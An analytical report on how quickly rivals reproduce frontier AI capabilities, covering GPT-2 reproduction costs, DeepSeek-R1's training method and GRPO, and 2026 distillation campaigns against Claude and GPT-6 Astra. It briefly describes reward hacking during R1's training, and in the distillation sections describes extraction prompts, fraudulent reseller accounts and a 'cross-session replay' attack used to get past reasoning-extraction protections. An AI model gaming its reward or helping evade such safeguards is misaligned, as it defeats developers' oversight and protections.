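If the cost fell threefold each year from $43,000, it would be about $20 after seven years, which is close to these results. If it fell 16-fold each year, it would be a small fraction of a cent, so the higher rate clearly doesn't fit GPT-2, even though Karpathy's price includes savings from better hardware. On paper, an H100 is about eight times as fast as the TPU chips OpenAI used, and its hourly price in his figures is also lower. Excluding both hardware savings, better methods and fuller use of the chips account for only about a 28-fold gain, or 1.6-fold a year.

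This is still a weak test of the highest estimates, which concern larger and more recent models. It fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that small models have gained relatively little from new methods. The pace may also change, because AI systems now do some of the work. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, mentions speedups to nanochat from "autoresearch", in which an AI agent runs experiments on its own. METR considers such public contests useful because they let researchers compare agents' contributions with years of human progress on the same task.

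All these contests have a fixed target, while the leading developers keep improving their models. They can use the same improved methods and spend more each year. If frontier training costs double every ten months, as in the estimate NTIA cites, a developer that spends $100 million on a run today will spend about $530 million in two years. If the cost of matching a given model falls threefold each year, a follower could by then match today's model for $11 million, but it would be two years behind.

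A low price for reproducing an old capability is also weak evidence of how long the first developer had it alone. Karpathy's $73 covers one successful run with methods that many people had spent years improving, and GPT-2's weights had been public since 2019. A rival that wants to end a developer's exclusive access within months has to pay much closer to the original price and have the chips and experienced staff ready when it learns that the capability exists.

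## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1: reproduction after the method was known

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a language model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. Groups reproducing GPT-3 had a detailed paper to work from, but OpenAI published very little about how it built o1. DeepSeek published R1's weights and described its training method, and within days much smaller groups were trying the method on their own models.

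### What OpenAI revealed

A reasoning model writes out its intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, explained that the company had used reinforcement learning to improve these steps. The model learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change approach when stuck. Two graphs showed that its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. Rivals could see that the method worked and that more compute would improve the results.

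OpenAI did not disclose o1's size, the training problems, the algorithm or what it rewarded in training. It published a few full chains of thought as examples but showed users only a summary. Its reasons for hiding the full chains from users included user experience, the chance to monitor the model's unaltered reasoning, and "competitive advantage". A rival that collected full chains of thought could have trained its own model on them.

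| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1, September 2024 (unreleased) | o1, December 2024 | R1, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,061 | 2,029 |

The first three columns of scores come from OpenAI's announcement and the last two from DeepSeek. DeepSeek found it hard to access o1 from mainland China, so it copied the December scores from OpenAI's reports. The two companies tested programming differently, so their programming ratings are only roughly comparable.

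The length of the lag depends on which version of o1 is compared with R1. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts it at 130 days, counting from the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high as R1 on a combined index to the release of R1's weights. On AIME alone, though, R1 was far better than o1-preview and about level with the December version of o1, released only 34 days before R1. Another Chinese company, Alibaba, had already passed o1-preview on AIME before the end of 2024 with QwQ-32B-Preview, which scored 50.0%.

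These lags are all measured between public dates, so they don't show how long OpenAI had exclusive access. OpenAI clearly had a better model than the one it released in September, and *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) mentions earlier rumours of the project under the codename "strawberry". OpenAI therefore probably had exclusive access for more than 130 days, unless DeepSeek also held R1 back for a long time.

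### Problems that a program can mark

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed version of the paper released with the model, describes DeepSeek's method. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, its general language model, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. It had trained this model on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not add any deliberately.

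DeepSeek first made a version called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to this base model without showing it any human examples of good reasoning. The paper's supplement lists the training problems: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, plus some software bugs to fix. A program could mark all of them, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running code against hidden tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are difficult to check automatically.

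A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a separate reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Guo and colleagues did not score the reasoning itself. They decided against using another neural network to judge it because models under heavy training tend to produce answers that such a judge wrongly scores highly, a problem called reward hacking.

Developers had already used reinforcement learning to make chatbots helpful and polite. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains that the technique suits mathematics and code better, because answers in those fields can be verified, whereas human preferences are an imperfect guide.

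### How GRPO updates the model

DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question the model writes 16 answers, and the program compares each answer's reward *r*ᵢ with the rest of the group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose all 16 answers have the right format, so that only correctness matters, and four are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

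| Correct answers out of 16 | Score of each correct answer | Score of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

A rare success or a rare failure therefore has a large effect on training. If every answer in a group is right, or every answer is wrong, no answer differs from the average, and the group provides no information about which answers to prefer. So the method needs a base model that already solves some of the problems some of the time.

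Training then adjusts the weights to increase the following quantity, averaged over the group:

min(*ρ*ᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(*ρ*ᵢ, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) *A*ᵢ) − *βD*

Here *ρ*ᵢ is the updated model's probability of writing answer *i*, divided by the model's probability of writing it when the answer was generated. Raising the total makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. The clip function removes the benefit of changing an answer's probability too much at once. *D* measures how far the model has moved from a saved reference version, and *β* sets how strongly that distance is penalized.

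The older standard algorithm, PPO, needs a second model, about as large as the one being trained, to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. That prediction is difficult when the model being trained may later reverse its reasoning. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory. But when DeepSeek compared the two on a 16-billion-parameter model, careful tuning brought PPO's performance close to GRPO's, so a rival could probably have succeeded without GRPO.

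R1-Zero's training took 10,400 updates with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers in all. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" appeared five to seven times as often as at the start. Guo and colleagues call this self-evolution, but the engineers also contributed. After 8,200 updates they doubled the maximum length of an answer, and both the scores and the typical length jumped.

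### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an argument. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives these problems as the reason for the further training stages that produced R1. In the table, Arena-Hard is a test in which another AI model judges answers to open-ended requests.

| Version | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 | Arena-Hard |
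|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on V3-Base | 77.9% | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | Trained V3-Base on thousands of readable chains of thought | 59.0% | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on problems a program can mark, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | Trained V3-Base on about 800,000 selected examples | 78.1% | 75.6 |
| R1 | More reinforcement learning, with added rewards for helpfulness and safety | 79.8% | 92.3 |

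To produce the readable chains of thought, DeepSeek took correct answers from R1-Zero, had V3 rewrite them and had people check the results. About 600,000 of the later examples came from rejection sampling, in which the model answers each problem several times and the developer keeps only the correct answers. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks.

DeepSeek had to use neural networks to judge helpfulness and safety, because a program can't grade an essay with simple rules. It limited these rewards to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, since longer training with them led to reward hacking. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) suggests that neural judges became feasible only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust.

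R1-Zero was already within two points of R1 on AIME. Most of the later work went into making the model pleasant and useful to the public. A company or government that only wanted answers to hard technical problems could have skipped that work.

### What R1 cost

| Stage | Nvidia H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Producing training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
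| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The supplement's figures cover only the stages after the base model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek had spent about $6 million on the base model, so turning it into a reasoning model added about 5% to that cost.

The $294,000 covers the rental price of chip time, but not salaries or the cost of buying 512 chips. It also omits earlier trials on a 30-billion-parameter model, which used different chips, and apparently the approaches that failed. DeepSeek had tried rewarding each reasoning step separately, but found it hard to define a step or tell whether it was correct. It also tried a search method like the one behind AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, but a text has far more possible continuations than a Go position has moves. The $6 million for V3 probably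 leaves out similar costs.

On 512 chips, R1-Zero took about 198 hours to train and R1 about 80, so the two main runs lasted less than 12 days in total. Most of the 130 days must have gone into other work, including finishing V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024. A rival with a comparable base model, the chips and the published method could in principle have repeated the training runs in two weeks, but it would first have needed software that could generate thousands of long answers, grade them and then update a 671-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek described its software for this but released only the code for running the finished model, along with samples of its data.

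### TinyZero, SimpleRL and Open-R1

The first reproductions of the method used far smaller models. On 24 January, four days after R1's release, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, announced TinyZero. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on multiplication and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to try a combination, check it and try another. The researchers put the cost at under $30.

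A group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology announced SimpleRL a day later. The group started with a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics, and trained it on only about 8,000 problems. Training took about a day and a half on 32 chips, which would cost about $2,300 at DeepSeek's price of $2 per chip-hour. The model's AIME score rose from 16.7% to 33.3%, a clear improvement, though the exam has only 30 problems. The group used PPO instead of GRPO, which is more evidence that the choice of algorithm was not decisive.

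Hugging Face started Open-R1 in late January to rebuild the data and training code that DeepSeek had not released. Its early 7-billion-parameter models were distillations, trained mainly on R1's answers. They showed that others could make good use of R1's output, but provided little evidence about whether R1's own training could be repeated.

TinyZero and SimpleRL reproduced DeepSeek's finding that rewarding correct final answers can teach a model to reason better, but neither reproduced R1 itself. SimpleRL scored well below even o1-preview's 44.6%, and TinyZero's model learned narrow tasks, where success is little evidence of ability in science or programming.

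DeepSeek's own experiments show why the method alone was not enough. In the supplement, the company reports that its early 7-billion and 16-billion-parameter models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer, and made no meaningful progress on AIME. A different 7-billion-parameter model, Alibaba's Qwen2-Math-7B, improved to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. Another Alibaba model, with 32 billion parameters, reached 47.0% after more than 10,000 training updates. The much larger V3-Base reached 77.9% with the same general method.

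A small model therefore needs suitable earlier training for the method to work at all, and a better base model can reach a higher score. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% when trained on R1's answers, much higher than with reinforcement learning, but this approach requires R1 to exist first.

Few people had a reason to reproduce R1 in full, because they could download it. Scientific American counted 10.9 million downloads from Hugging Face by September 2025. So the lack of a well-known full reproduction is weak evidence that one would have been difficult. DeepSeek had also published V3-Base, by far the most expensive part of R1 to produce, so anyone with enough chips could have started from the same model.

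### Did seeing o1 speed DeepSeek up?

As with GPT-3, the public demonstration of o1 may have made rivals more willing to commit chips to the idea. A demonstration can also change how researchers interpret failure. When DeepSeek's first small models made no progress, o1's results would have given the company a good reason to try a larger model rather than conclude that the approach didn't work, if it had already seen them. DeepSeek does not date those early trials, so they may have come before o1.

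Several companies were already working in this direction. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* calls the combination of language models with AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning a "holy grail" for many leading labs. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a news article on o1's release, notes that Anthropic's models had been producing hidden reasoning text for months, though OpenAI took the idea much further.

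DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1-preview. The training text for its base model, V3, ended in July 2024, so DeepSeek had probably begun work on that model before the announcement too.

The supplement is ambiguous about whether DeepSeek ran its experiments on Qwen2-Math-7B before OpenAI launched o1. It places them "prior to the launch" of o1, which could mean that DeepSeek had seen the effect before anyone outside OpenAI knew of o1. But the stated purpose was to use a base model that could not have picked up reasoning text from o1, which would require only that Alibaba had released the base model before o1 launched. At least some of the testing took place after R1's release, because DeepSeek also reports the trained model's score on AIME 2025, an exam held in February 2025.

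The speed of DeepSeek's response is easier to explain if the company was already close. A company starting from nothing in September 2024 would have had four months to obtain a strong base model, a large set of problems with checkable answers and reinforcement learning software. Alibaba, the other fast follower, also had its own language models and had released a mathematical one in August. OpenAI's announcement probably saved both companies some time by confirming which of several research directions was worth the compute. It could plausibly have saved them a few months, but not years, because DeepSeek already had most of what it needed.

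DeepSeek took about four months to match o1 after a demonstration and a few hints, and TinyZero took four days to show the effect after R1's publication fully described the method. But TinyZero had a far easier target, so the difference between four months and four days greatly exaggerates how much the publication helped. A small group with the full description still could not have matched o1 in four days.

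### How much developers disclose in 2026

Leading developers now reveal much less about training than DeepSeek did. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish enough about how they train their strongest models for another company to do the same. Their public reports mostly cover what a model can do and how they tested its safety. Even Moonshot AI, which released the weights of Kimi K3, withheld part of the training method.

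There is no clear public case from 2026 of a rival reproducing a recent frontier method from its developer's disclosure alone. Such a case would be hard to identify, because rivals can combine several approaches and developers of closed models rarely explain which they used. Even the reproduction of o1 is an imperfect example, since DeepSeek had its own earlier research as well as OpenAI's announcement. A company that sells access to a new capability also reveals that the capability is possible, even if it keeps the method secret, because it has to show customers that the product works.

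## Distillation of Claude and GPT-6 Astra in 2026

Customers can use any answer from a model's API as a training example, so a company that sells access to a model also gives rivals the material to imitate it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI accused Chinese developers of collecting such answers on a huge scale. By October the press was reporting that the targets included GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model since September.

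### How a student model learns from a teacher

Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. The student's developer sends the teacher a question *x*, records the answer as a series of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂, … *y*ₙ, and trains the student to predict each token from the ones before it. Training lowers this total, called the loss:

*L* = −[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)]

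Here *p* is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. A token the student gave a 1% chance adds 4.6 to the loss, and one it gave a 90% chance adds 0.1. The procedure is the same as in ordinary training on web pages, but the text comes from a better source.

The most valuable text is the teacher's reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Suppose the teacher solves a competition problem in 5,000 tokens of working and arrives at 204. A student trained only on the answer has to work out how to reach it or memorise it. Training on the working gives the student thousands of small steps, each following closely from the last, from which it can learn which methods to try and how to check a result.

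A trace also saves the student's developer much of the cost of reinforcement learning. Suppose the student can solve a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. If it writes answers in groups of 16, as DeepSeek's R1 did, more than 98% of the groups contain no correct answer, so the student learns nothing from them, but the developer still pays for every attempt. A trace from the teacher gives the developer a worked solution immediately, because the teacher's developer has already paid for the search. Hindustan Times reports that American firms now use more than half of their computing resources for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from 5% in early 2024.

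The same article cites a study in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* of a small model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples from its strongest model. The small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. The 32-billion-parameter model in DeepSeek's R1 paper also improved more from training on R1's answers than from reinforcement learning. In both cases DeepSeek owned the teacher model and could see all of its reasoning, so an outsider working through an API should expect smaller gains.

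Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, then used the grades as rewards in its own reinforcement learning. Other distillers use a teacher model to write tens of thousands of new training problems. A student trained in these ways could in principle become better than its teacher at some tasks, because it isn't only imitating the teacher's answers.

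### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported

In that post, dated 23 February, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its reply) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, who spread the requests over many accounts and opened a new one whenever Anthropic closed an old one. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers.

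No single distillation request looked suspicious. A typical one told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Anthropic noticed the pattern when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of such a prompt tens of thousands of times. It detected MiniMax's distillation campaign before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

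Anthropic addressed the subject again in a report of 10 September. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists the seven companies that Anthropic named: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. The table gives Anthropic's minimum counts of exchanges for five of them.

| Company | February report | September report |
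|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Named again |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million, June and July |

Alibaba's total of 151 million answers is nearly 190 times the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used for its small models, though a distiller would discard many of the answers. Collecting all of them would also have been cheap, at about $7.6 million, assuming 1,000 tokens per answer and the price of $50 per million output tokens that Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives for Fable. Answers with long reasoning could cost ten times as much.

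Anthropic's counts are hard to compare. In June, it told two senators that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. The September report gives five times as many exchanges but only about 3,500 accounts, for a period that partly overlaps. Exame reports that Anthropic linked those 3,500 accounts by a fixed prompt they all used. The two counts therefore probably cover different sets of accounts.

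Most of the alleged campaigns targeted reasoning traces. Alibaba used a fixed prompt to make Claude write out its reasoning before answering, then trained three versions of its Qwen models on the results. DeepSeek had earlier asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer. Such a reconstruction may not match the model's actual reasoning, but it can still be good training text. Moonshot is said to have obtained the traces through a "cross-session replay" attack that evaded Anthropic's protections against this kind of extraction.

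Moonshot and DeepSeek also allegedly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests and presented Claude's replies as those of its own model, Kimi. This would have given Moonshot Claude's answers to real customers' questions and improved the service those customers received. Some of the forwarded requests contained sensitive information about people and companies.

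OpenAI made a similar accusation on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). It said it had disrupted a campaign, active since July, to extract hidden reasoning from its models. OpenAI found related activity by more than 15,000 users and attributed a core group of them to people linked to Moonshot.

The claim about GPT-6 Astra comes from an October report by The Information, an American technology news site, which IBTimes UK summarises in *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. In the report, people with direct knowledge said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on Astra's outputs for Kimi K3.1 Pro and V4.1-Flash 1017 respectively. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September and Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro on its API on 23 October, which left Moonshot at most 50 days to collect Astra's answers, train on them and test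 the result. That is long enough for a late stage of training on top of K3, but Astra can't have contributed to K3 because Moonshot released K3 before Astra launched.

### The evidence and the denials

Anthropic says it traced, with high confidence, each of the February campaigns to a company. It used internet addresses, shared payment methods and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen some of the same users on their own platforms. But Anthropic has not published the logs, so outsiders can't check who sent the requests or how Anthropic counted them. It may have good reasons not to publish them, since they could expose customers' data and show distillers how to avoid detection. The evidence for the Astra claims is weaker and comes largely from anonymous sources. IBTimes UK points out that nobody has published server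 logs, account records or training data to support them.

Anthropic and OpenAI also stand to gain from the accusations. They compete with the companies they accuse, whose models are often much cheaper. Anthropic has long supported limits on chip exports to China, and its February post argues that distillation strengthens the case for them. If Chinese progress depends on American models, it is not evidence that the limits have failed.

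Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. When the White House made the same accusation in April, the Chinese Embassy in Washington called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. At a meeting with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials instead defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments.

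Reuters described the Chengdu meeting in an investigation that The Straits Times ran as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from universities into industry. In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba researchers published a paper in April 2025 on using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages.

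These documents matter because they don't come from the accusers. They make it hard to argue that Chinese developers avoid using the outputs of American models, and one of them is a paper from Alibaba, which Anthropic later accused. But the documented projects are small, open and based on older models. They don't confirm that anyone used thousands of false accounts, or that Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges. The exact totals are less reliable than the broader claim that the campaigns took place in some form, which is probably true because two competing American companies describe similar methods and the Chinese literature shows a clear demand for the data.

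Similar behaviour between models is weaker evidence of distillation than it looks. Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but any model trained on web pages will pick up some text that those systems generated, as R1's base model did.

The word "theft" is also disputed. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its answers to build competing models, and Anthropic's forbid training such models without permission, so the accusations mainly concern broken contracts and false accounts. According to Hindustan Times, few Chinese researchers see an ethical problem, because American developers trained their own models on text they took freely from the internet. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent US developers building products on Chinese open-weight models,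 although the Chinese companies published those weights for others to use.

### Anthropic's defences and the move to OpenAI

Anthropic's first defences were classifiers that look for attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, tools that detect coordinated accounts, and stricter checks on accounts for students, start-ups and security researchers. It later closed a loophole, found in August, that had exposed the reasoning behind Claude's answers, and began charging for requests that Claude refuses because they look like distillation. The company says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign starting.

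Anthropic says early results suggest that these measures cut the data that distillers harvest by 90–99%, but warns that the effect may not last. Hindustan Times reports that the measures might cost the company about 5–7% of its revenue. A business probably wouldn't accept that loss unless it thought distillation was costing it more or was dangerous for other reasons. Anthropic says it is concerned that Chinese companies release near-frontier models with no protection against misuse.

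However, the company can only measure the distillation it detects. If some distillers have learned to look like ordinary customers, the company no longer counts their requests, and the real reduction is smaller. Even the claimed reduction may leave a lot of distillation. Alibaba's alleged campaign peaked at almost 3 million exchanges a day. A 90% cut would leave almost 300,000 a day, enough to collect 800,000 examples in three days, and a 99% cut would leave enough to collect them in a month. Matching a frontier model takes far more data than that, but a distiller who chooses questions carefully needs fewer answers. Distillers can also still use answers they collected before the new defences.

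Distillers can avoid the API by buying conversations from people who use Claude legitimately. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) calls this route elusive. Anthropic can't tell whether a programmer keeps the record of a day's work or sells it.

Companies that are restricted from distilling one model can also switch to another. The sources behind the October report said that Anthropic's restrictions pushed the Chinese companies towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser. If so, Anthropic's defences cost it revenue while the Chinese companies kept a supply of answers from a frontier model. Distillation needs only one good source model, so a company can use the least protected of several comparable ones. Anthropic says it shares technical signs of distillation with other developers and cloud companies, but this would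 help only if they also accept losing revenue to restrict access.

### How much distillation matters

Researchers put Chinese AI about three to six months behind the best American models. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, Hindustan Times reports. On that estimate, Chinese developers would still match an American model within a year without distillation.

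An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people who know Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Chinese developers contribute a great deal themselves. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at the leading AI conference, although many of them work in the United States. DeepSeek published R1's algorithm before o1 appeared, and any distiller needs a strong base model of its own. Chinese companies lack chips most of all. Each of America's technology giants has a larger stock of advanced chips than all of its Chinese competitors combined, and distillation lets a company with few chips benefit from training that someone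 else has paid for.

The size of the gap between American and Chinese models over time doesn't settle how much distillation helped the Chinese companies. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP, includes approximate scores on an index that combines more than 50 tests. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The Chinese companies were therefore closest before any of the campaigns for which Anthropic has published counts. But American agencies date distillation campaigns back to late 2024, and nobody has published how much data the early ones produced. SCSP also cautions that converging scores don't show what caused the convergence.

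ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, may offer better evidence. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not use distillation to improve its models. According to the Chinese technology blog LatePost, he said that distillation could keep closing the gap with the frontier but would hardly let a company overtake it. He also admitted that the decision was causing ByteDance to fall behind. ByteDance is rich and employs many good researchers, so a noticeable loss from giving up distillation would support an estimate like Khan's. However, one company's account of its own choice is limited evidence, because an executive might also use the decision not to distill as an excuse for a weak model.

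Khan's estimate seems more plausible than the claim that distillation explains most of China's progress, because it allows for both the large value of the traces and the strength of the companies that use them. The estimate can be tested if Anthropic's defences last and OpenAI adopts similar ones, since the gap should then widen by several months.

A Chinese company that learns mainly from the answers of an American rival's models slows down when the rival does. Hindustan Times argues that this dependence could make it easier for the United States to regulate AI, because China would be less likely to overtake it in the meantime. Cutting off distillation entirely might push more Chinese developers to follow ByteDance and build independent research that could eventually take them past the frontier.

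### Government responses

In a White House memo on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The government promised to share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would frighten China's developers. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments, according to TechRadar.

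On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened stronger measures against covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounts to theft. He mentioned sanctions and the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists the American models each firm targeted and describes how the firms disguised their requests. According to CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the firms' development strategy. China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

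The US government announced on 16 November that it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips. When Reuters asked about distillation the next day, the Commerce Department pointed Reuters to earlier statements, including Bessent's, which suggests that Bessent had not yet carried out the threat.

Chip limits could reduce or increase distillation. Anthropic argues that a distiller needs advanced chips to train on millions of answers, so a shortage restricts distillation as well as ordinary training. But a shortage also makes distillation more attractive. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that it appeals to developers with little computing power because they can reuse the answer to one expensive query many times. Tighter limits would probably leave Chinese companies with weaker models overall but more dependent on answers from American models.

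A more direct measure, suggested by the export order on Fable 5, would be to treat access to a model as an export. The government could then require a licence before any Chinese developer receives a frontier model's answers. This would mostly burden American companies, which would have to identify the real customer behind every reseller. In June, Anthropic could not even verify its users' nationality.

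### Selling access and keeping a capability exclusive

If a developer waits *h*₁ months before it lets outsiders use a model, and a rival then needs *d* months to collect answers, train on them and test the result, then

*T*distillation − *T*₀ = *h*₁ + *d*

MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within a day suggests that collection can start almost at once, so most of *d* goes into gathering enough data and training. If a rival could distil a capability in three months or reproduce it independently in nine, a developer that sells the model on the day it is finished has exclusive access for three months. Waiting four months before selling extends this to seven months, and never selling extends it to nine, because the rival must then reproduce the capability independently.

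A company can also sell a model while withholding some of its abilities, as Anthropic does by blocking most hacking requests to Fable 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that all seven Chinese companies targeted generally available models, not Mythos. Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities, found the defences too hard to get past, and turned to the older Opus 4.6. The block seems to have protected the capability Anthropic most wanted to keep, while customers could still use the rest of the model.

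Withholding a whole model costs far more than the 5–7% of revenue that Anthropic might lose through its defences, because a model that nobody can buy brings in no money to pay for its successor's chips. A developer that depends on API sales can't afford to withhold its main product for long. It can more easily withhold a narrow capability, such as hacking, that only a small share of its customers would pay for.

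Even then, withholding access does nothing to slow a rival's independent research. In late September, Anthropic warned that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos in hacking. Mythos 5 had come out less than four months earlier, and Zhipu had apparently never had access to it.

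## Kimi K3.1 Pro and the lag of open-weight models

A rival that catches up with a frontier model may keep the weights of its own model private. If it publishes them, anyone with enough chips can use the capability without asking a developer for access. Researchers measure how long open-weight models take to catch up by comparing each one with earlier closed models. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI had published on 4 November.

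### How the lag is counted

Raschka takes the day on which a model's weights became public and looks back to the first day on which the public could use a closed model with at least the same score, *s*:

lag at release = *T*weights − *T*closed(*s*)

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index, a scale published by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis. The first closed model to reach that level was Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September, 64 days before 4 November.

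| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 days |

The lag grows by one day every day between open-weight releases, because the best open model's score stays the same while the closed model it matches gets older. By 3 December, 29 days after Moonshot published the weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Suppose an open-weight developer published a new leading model every 100 days, each 64 days behind at release. The lag would climb from 64 to 164 days between releases and average 114.

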